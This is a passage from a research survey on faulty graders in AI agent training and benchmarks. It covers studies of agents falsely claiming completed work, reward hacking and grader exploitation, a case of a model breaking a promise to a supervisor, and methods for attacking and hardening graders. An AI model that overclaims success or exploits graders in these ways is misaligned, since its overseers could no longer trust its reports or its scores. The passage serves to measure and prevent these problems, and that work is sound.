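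For example, one function should compute a given term of an arithmetic progression, but a bug makes it return the previous term. When asked for the fifth term of 1, 3, 5 and so on, it returns 7 instead of 9, which proves the bug. Before reinforcement learning, one model's most likely answer was "correct", although three of its eight sampled answers gave an input that proves the bug.

If the model finds a valid input with probability *p* and earns a reward *r* for it, looking for one earns *pr* on average. The model should therefore keep looking for valid inputs when *pr*/*b* is above 1, where *b* is the reward for an unchecked claim of success. The same model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so a valid input had to earn more than about 1.36 times as much as an unchecked claim.

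Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions that also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant test items. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but most runs with a ratio well below 1 did.

Runs with a ratio slightly below 1 could recover if the model got better at the honest task quickly enough. On the logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers fell at first in all four runs with a real check, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four control runs collapsed. In those runs, the honest answer earned its reward at random, with the same average at the start, so getting better at the task did not increase the reward.

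In the experiment, training on correct functions also made the models more likely to answer "correct" on buggy ones. In code runs just above the threshold, honesty fell almost to zero before recovering. In the one run that used only buggy functions, honesty rose from the start.

In one version of the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from a collapsed model's internal activations. The model evidently still had the information it needed to answer honestly.

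This is direct evidence that a grader's mistake can train a model to make false claims. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the claim was itself the answer that the program graded. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to unit tests that don't take an agent's report as input.

### How often agents' reports are false

Several groups have compared agents' reports with what the agents did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language-model judge then checked whether the agent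 claimed in its report to have completed the review, admitted the gap or didn't mention it.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that control robots. The agents must declare success or failure when they stop, and they can't see the grader's verdict. Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, also has agents record success or failure in a database. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers.

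| Study | Compared with | Runs or reports counted | False or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail service | Final database | Failed runs | 45% and 47% |
| Advani, telecom service | Final state | Failed runs | 3% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Final state of the apps | Failed runs with a recorded claim | 75.8% |
| *CodeActionBench*, three set-ups | Grader's verdict | Failed attempts | 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% |
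| Smyth and colleagues | Record of files opened | Incomplete reviews | 52.8% claimed a full review, 27.5% hid the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | Record of the session | All reports | 37.2% |

The last row counts reports with at least one false or unsupported claim of any kind, including a wrong technical explanation. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success.

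The rates also vary with the model and the task. In the customer-service runs, false success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, but Advani found only 15 cases and had no second domain of this kind to compare. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make thorough review hard, so their rates won't hold for every task.

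False reports can hide serious omissions. In the review tasks, which used files with planted defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

None of these studies measures how often agents claim success on failed work that the grader passes, which is the rate that matters for the argument about training. Advani and *CodeActionBench* count only runs that the grader failed, which would have received no reward in training. If the agent with *p* = 0.2 claimed success in 45% of the runs that the grader failed, and at the same rate in the runs that the grader wrongly passed, 22.5% of its rewarded runs would contain a false report. The first calculation gave 50% because the agent in it always claimed success.

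*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are generally not enough to identify wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to check the work separately to measure the false-positive rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in ordinary use, an automated monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. The monitor read the models' reasoning and counted minor cases as well as false claims of completed work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work in ChatGPT from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. It also describes a coding session in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't.

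A model that seldom gives misleading reports in everyday use can still give them often when it leaves work incomplete. In the file reviews, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### Causes other than grader error

Agents can make false reports without ever being rewarded for one. The AppWorld runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all released before DeepSeek-R1 popularized training on automatically checked rewards. Wrong passes in such training are therefore unlikely to be the main reason why 75.8% of the models' recorded outcomes in failed runs were false.

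The AppWorld results also don't follow the pattern the incentive calculation suggests. False claims made up 88.2% of these failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, although failed work would earn a larger share of the reward on hard tasks. By contrast, Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks.

A model can also learn to claim success falsely by imitation, without being rewarded for it. Models learn from human text, some of it deceptive, and from teacher models' passing runs. A student model that copies a wrong fix from one of these runs also copies the confident summary at the end.

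Preference training, which favours the replies that people or models rate higher, can have a similar effect. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and that such training can make models more convincing without a matching gain in correctness. A rater may well prefer a report that claims the work is complete to one that admits a gap.

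Smyth and colleagues also describe a cause that involves no mistaken reward. If a model can complete nearly all of its training tasks, learning to finish the work and learning to report that the work is finished lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. A model that has learned only to report that the work is finished will behave well until it gets a task long or tedious enough to leave unfinished.

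Some false reports are honest mistakes. The agent that tried to repair the database may not have noticed that its routine discarded the commands, and a robot's camera may not show that an object has slipped. This explanation is weaker for the file reviews, because the agent's own record shows which files it never opened.

### Evidence from changes in training

OpenAI's system card lists grader error as one possible cause, since models may learn to trick fallible graders when successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI then changed the incentive by giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On a wholly impossible task *p* is zero, so in the calculation above, admitting failure earns more than claiming success if its reward exceeds the false-positive rate.

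| Situation | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tool that doesn't work | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The large drops suggest that rewards influence how honestly a model reports. They don't show that wrong passes caused o3's behaviour, because the two models differ in many other ways and the tests resemble the new training tasks. The GPT-5.6 results on file reviews suggest that honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

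Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its honesty. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

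The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to complete a coding task. The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

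The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader can cause dishonest behaviour, and that this sensitivity grew between the two versions. It can't show that false positives produced the sensitivity, because a grader that makes no mistakes also rewards finishing the task and gives no reward for keeping a promise when doing so means sacrificing the result.

Højmark and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of exploitation by using the same method to compare gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy trained to exploit its graders. They measured whether the models would adopt a harmless coding style that the grader supposedly preferred. The average shift towards that style was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the copy. For another model, Kimi K2.5, exploit training raised the average shift from 2 points to 15. Learning to exploit graders can therefore make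 a model follow their preferences more generally, but the comparison measured coding style, not false reports.

Learning to exploit graders can also affect an agent's behaviour well beyond how it reports its work. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published a study of models that had learned to exploit graders in coding environments from production training. According to Smyth and colleagues, the exploitation led to broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour outside those coding tasks. Standard safety training based on human feedback removed the misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chat but not in tests of agents.

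Højmark and colleagues cite the same study for a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the exploit, so that using it no longer goes against what the developer asked for. The remedy's partial success suggests that the harm depends on both the reward and whether the model treats its behaviour as cheating.

This limits what the study implies about ordinary wrong passes. Zhang's small models earned rewards for buggy programs that read as honest attempts, and Zhang points out that such programs don't involve the cheating behind MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. Zhang didn't test for wider misbehaviour or measure what the models claimed about their work. An agent that overlooks a case and passes a weak test has no reason to think its report is false. But if an agent cuts a file short to satisfy a size check and then reports a working snapshot, it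 does have reason to think so, and rewarding that run is much closer to what MacDiarmid and colleagues studied.

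## Finding and repairing faulty graders

Developers can find many faulty graders before any agent attempts the tasks by submitting outputs whose correct verdict they already know. The table lists five such checks, roughly in order of effort, with the closest items from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of good practices by Zhu and colleagues. Item numbers start with T for task validity, O for outcome validity or R for reporting.

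| Check | What it finds | What it misses | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution several times | Tests that reject known correct work, broken set-ups, unstable verdicts | Every wrong pass | T.9, O.f.2 |
| Run a do-nothing agent | Expected states identical to the starting state, judges that accept empty replies | Any fault that needs some output to trigger it | O.g.3, R.12–13 |
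| Run a random-answer agent | Answers that are easy to guess or list | Plausible but faulty work | O.b.2, O.b.3, O.h.2 |
| Submit deliberately broken solutions | Missing tests, narrow inputs, loose tolerances | Faults that nobody thought to plant | O.d.2, O.e.3 |
| Review passing runs by hand | Wrong passes that agents really produce | Rare faults, and correct work that the grader rejected | T.10, R.8–9 |

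### The reference solution and trivial agents

Developers need to run the reference solution first because its failure makes the later checks hard to interpret. If nothing can pass a task, a failed attack on its grader is weak evidence that the grader is sound. They also need to rerun the solution after release, since tasks that depend on software packages or websites can stop working. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found 12 such cases. Cheaper language-model auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, but rerunning the reference solution caught it every time.

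Running the do-nothing agent takes little computing time and would have exposed its 38% pass rate on τ-bench before release. Developers can also run variants, such as an agent that always answers "N/A" or one that copies out everything it can read. A random-answer agent should draw from plausible answers, and a second version should always give the most common one. Any task that one of these agents passes needs either a repair or a written explanation.

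A grader can pass the first two checks and still accept plausible wrong work. Dan and colleagues report that on all 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. Yet Rajan later got wrong patches accepted on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Deliberately broken solutions

A developer can produce a broken solution by changing the reference solution's code, corrupting its output, or asking a language model for a wrong solution that passes. Rajan corrupted outputs, which needs no language model, and found five loose graders on scientific tasks. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table of results, so it gave full reward even after Rajan had replaced the locations of the optimum with "not a number".

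Rajan repaired four of the five graders. The fifth accepts a map of a material property in which every value is too large by a factor of 1.34. To repair it, an expert would need to decide how far a legitimate method may underestimate or overestimate the property, because too tight a tolerance would reject correct work.

The developer should keep a supposedly broken solution only after finding an input, within the task's requirements, on which it gives a wrong result. Du and colleagues did this with kernels.

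### How many passing runs to review

Reading a random sample of passing runs puts a limit on the wrong share of passes. If that share is *w*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen passes are all correct is (1 − *w*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *w* gives the 95% upper bound:

*w* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

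| Passes reviewed, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the wrong share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the reviewers find one wrong pass, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*.

The bound assumes that the reviewers recognise every wrong pass. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. It also assumes independent draws, so sampling one run per task is safer than sampling ten runs of the same task. The bound holds only for the agent that produced the runs, since another agent may succeed less often or look for gaps in the tests.

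A grader's false-positive rate can be much higher than the share of its passes that are wrong. Suppose an agent passes 800 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers check 100 of the passes and find no faults. Up to 3% of the passes, or 24 runs, could still be wrong. If all 200 rejected runs were also wrong, the grader would have passed 24 of 224 wrong runs, a false-positive rate of nearly 11%.

Developers can find more faults per hour by reading runs that look suspicious, or by writing new tests for each run as TestJack does. But the rule of three doesn't apply to runs chosen this way, so developers who also want to estimate how common faults are need a separate random sample. Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling, with a stated uncertainty, when a full review would cost too much.

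### Why stricter tests reject correct work

A test suite usually passes an output only if every test succeeds, so adding a test can turn passes into failures but never the reverse. This can lower the false-positive rate, but it can also raise the false-negative rate. If each of 50 new tests independently rejected 1% of correct solutions, together they would reject 39%.

Tests written by language models can be much worse than that. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six of the faulty tests and found ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path and a check that expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. If a developer had added these tests without running them, most correct solutions would have failed.

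Rajan's repair procedure therefore discards any test that the reference solution fails. The remaining tests can still be useless, because the wrong patch may pass them too. A language-model judge decided whether each test would block the wrong patch it targeted. Among the remaining tests, 42 of the judge's verdicts that a test would block its patch could be checked by running the test, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong because the patch passed.

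These errors make a judge's count of repaired tasks unreliable. In the run without the gate, the judge counted seven of eight exposed tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of nine repaired tasks out of 11 from the June version of Rajan's paper. Rajan has since withdrawn that figure because it also relied on the judge.

The more reliable procedure is to run every new test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's training data and for all nine found in Open-SWE-Traces. For the other 34 SWE-smith fixes, no model-written test met both conditions.

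Such a test may still reject correct solutions that differ from the reference solution. Zhong and colleagues had this problem when they repaired KernelBench's grader automatically and checked each repair only against the reference solution. One repair blocked a PyTorch function that legitimate kernels may well need to compile custom code. The check missed this error because the reference solution doesn't use that function. Trying each new test on several independently written solutions would catch more of these errors.

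### Repairing graders by attacking them

Zhong and colleagues automated the search for faults with three language-model agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the task without solving it.
2. A fixer changes the grader to block the successful attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the change is undone.

The agents repeat these steps until the hacker stops finding attacks or the budget runs out. The hacker may read the grader's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger one might find without it.

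To test the repaired graders, Zhong and colleagues gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of publicly known exploits. Its success rate fell only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, but from 62% to 0% on KernelBench. All the KernelBench tasks they worked on share one grader, so a repair found on one task protects the rest, while most Terminal-Bench tasks have their own tests.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the loop. It moves each grader into a separate environment that receives only the files the task should produce, so the agent can't alter the grader. The method also accepts a repair only if the repaired grader keeps its substantive checks, passes a set of known correct solutions and lets a new honest attempt succeed. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's runs that succeeded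 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of run | Original grader | Separate environment | Separate environment and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack by a model that can read the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the grader accounted for over two thirds of the fall in attacks without hints, and the honest success rate hardly changed. But separation did almost nothing against a model that could read the grader. Even after the repairs, that model succeeded in most of its attacks. This is a serious weakness for public benchmarks, since anyone can read their graders.

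The graders passed more honest attempts, but also more attacks, when repairs had to meet the requirements for acceptance. In this comparison, the fixer repaired each grader once, after seeing up to 15 attacks. With the requirements, 93.8% of honest attempts and 24.5% of attacks without hints succeeded. Without them, the rates were 83.0% and 18.6%.

The drop from 69.9% to 12.1% was measured with a different attacker, working without hints, on a different selection of tasks, so it doesn't show that the newer method is several times better than the older one. A closer comparison is Gemini 3.1 Pro with known exploits, whose success rate in the newer study fell from 23.2% to 1.0%. Separating the grader, with no other change, lowered it to 3.3%.

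The number of tasks exposed before the repairs is also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues count 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 as exposed, while Zhong and colleagues count 13. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful attacks, so the two counts may come from largely the same runs under different rules.

### Two benchmarks after repair

OpenAI responded to the faults in SWE-bench Pro by calling for new benchmarks built by experienced software developers. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired SWE-bench Pro instead, changing 391 of its 731 tasks and discarding 89.

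An automated audit first flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised. Two more audits then flagged 200 tasks. In one, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. In the other, several agents attempted every task, and a judge decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The audit that used agent attempts found 39 tasks that the comparison had missed, because some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

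Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether these flags were justified, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks. Rajan's summary gives 50 minutes per task because it divides the same hours by all 480 repaired or discarded tasks. The full repair probably took longer than 404 hours, since it also included the first round of revisions and a final review that changed 340 more tasks. If reading a passing run also took two hours, reading the 300 clean passes needed for a 1% bound would take about 600 hours.

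Engineers tested changes to the instructions on a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The colleague wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the engineers adopted the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for missing requirements, but it can't reveal a test that accepts incorrect solutions.

Most of the repairs made the grader less likely to reject correct solutions. Of the 480 tasks, 403 had unstated requirements, contradictions or technical defects that could make correct solutions fail. The team discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests, because its engineers did not write new tests. That policy helps explain why Rajan still found so many exposed tasks afterwards. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the benchmark, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many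 of those passes are wrong.

The team did fix some causes of wrong passes. It corrected the program that reads the test log, which had been dropping some failures in 47 tasks. The new set-up also applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading. Some agents without network access had faked a missing software package outside the patch, so their work passed in their original environment but failed in the fresh one.

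Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, 11 of them with help from corrections by the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Buchanan and colleagues describe how language-model agents gathered user reports and past runs, classified each task's fault and proposed a repair, which a human maintainer had to approve.

The agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repairs, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy because the agents helped draw up the list. On 34 tasks from another collection, where people reviewed every task, 12 of the 14 tasks the agents flagged had real faults. The agents missed a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdicts varied and a question with two plausible answers.

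Most agents scored higher after the repairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points. Five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. A few repairs stopped wrong solutions from passing. Rajan checked 142 passing runs on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks with thin tests and found four wrong ones across two tasks. In one, the agent's program for drawing random samples failed on skewed distributions, but the grader had tested it only on the symmetric bell curve. Version 2.1 fixes neither task.

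### Repairing the reward during training

In training, a developer can repair the grader, correct the reward for the grader's known error rates, or have a trusted grader check some of the runs. Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that researchers have tested these remedies on different kinds of error, so the results can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result | Main limitation |
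|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the weakest test suites | Wrong programs that pass short Python exercises | Repairing 18 suites removed about half of the rewarded errors | Covers only the tasks that someone audits |
| Retrain a language-model judge | Worthless replies that the policy learned to produce | Prevented all eight collapses in one study | New searches still find replies that the judge accepts |
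| Correct the reward | Random errors, and correct answers rejected for their format | 1.2 to 6.7 points with real graders | Failed when wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes |
| Use a trusted grader at intervals | Planted faults that the policy could trigger | Checking one step in ten rescued most stalled policies, but preventing collapse took one in two | The policy kept producing the trigger |

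One way to correct the reward applies the formula for a benchmark's true success rate to single runs. With a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b*, a verdict *r* of 1 or 0 becomes

corrected reward = (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, a pass receives a reward of 1.06 and a failure receives −0.12. Correct runs then get 1 on average and wrong runs get 0, as they would with a perfect grader. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

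The correction divides by *J*, so it becomes unstable when the grader is poor. At *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, a pass gets a reward of 5 and a failure gets −5, and chance errors dominate the training signal. A second version needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. In a test where the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, this version raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%.

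Neither version has been tested on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger, and there is good reason to doubt that either would help. The correction depends only on the verdict, so a worthless reply that passes gets the same reward as a correct solution. The false-positive rate also rises above the estimate used in the formula as the policy produces more such replies.

Repairing the grader is the better remedy for such errors because it removes the reward for the trigger. In Liu and colleagues' case of malformed commands, for example, the collapses stopped once the grader checked the model's raw output. A trusted grader can help detect faults, even if it is too slow to score every run, by scoring a sample throughout training. A widening gap between its scores and the reward shows that the policy is exploiting a fault in the training grader.

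Choosing which runs to check may matter as much as choosing how many. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy's own majority answer served as the answer key. Obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

The evidence for all these remedies is limited. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

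### What to publish about a grader

Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. In their checklist, they ask developers to describe what they did about known flaws, estimate the effect on scores and explain how to interpret the results. For training environments, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a rate measured before training may no longer hold by the end.

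Combined with the checks in this section, their advice suggests publishing the following:

- the grader's version and settings, with a record of changes, since Buchanan and colleagues found that repairs can move an agent by up to three places on a leaderboard
- whether the agent can reach the grader, the tests or the answers
- the results of the reference solution, the do-nothing agent and the best fixed or random answer
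- the number of tasks on which an attack succeeded, with the attacking model, its budget and what it could read
- the number of passing and rejected runs that people reviewed, how they chose them and what they found
- the individual verdicts and outputs, so that others can grade them again
- for training, the reward alongside a trusted grader's verdicts on the same sample of runs

Most of this can be reported in a few lines. For a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, the developers might report that the reference solution passes every task in five repeated runs, that an agent that does nothing passes none, and that a named model with three attempts per task got wrong solutions accepted on 14 tasks. They might also report that two engineers read 100 randomly chosen passes by the leading agent and found none wrong. Readers would then know that the graders for at least 7% of the tasks can accept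 wrong solutions, and that probably no more than 3% of the leading agent's passes are wrong.
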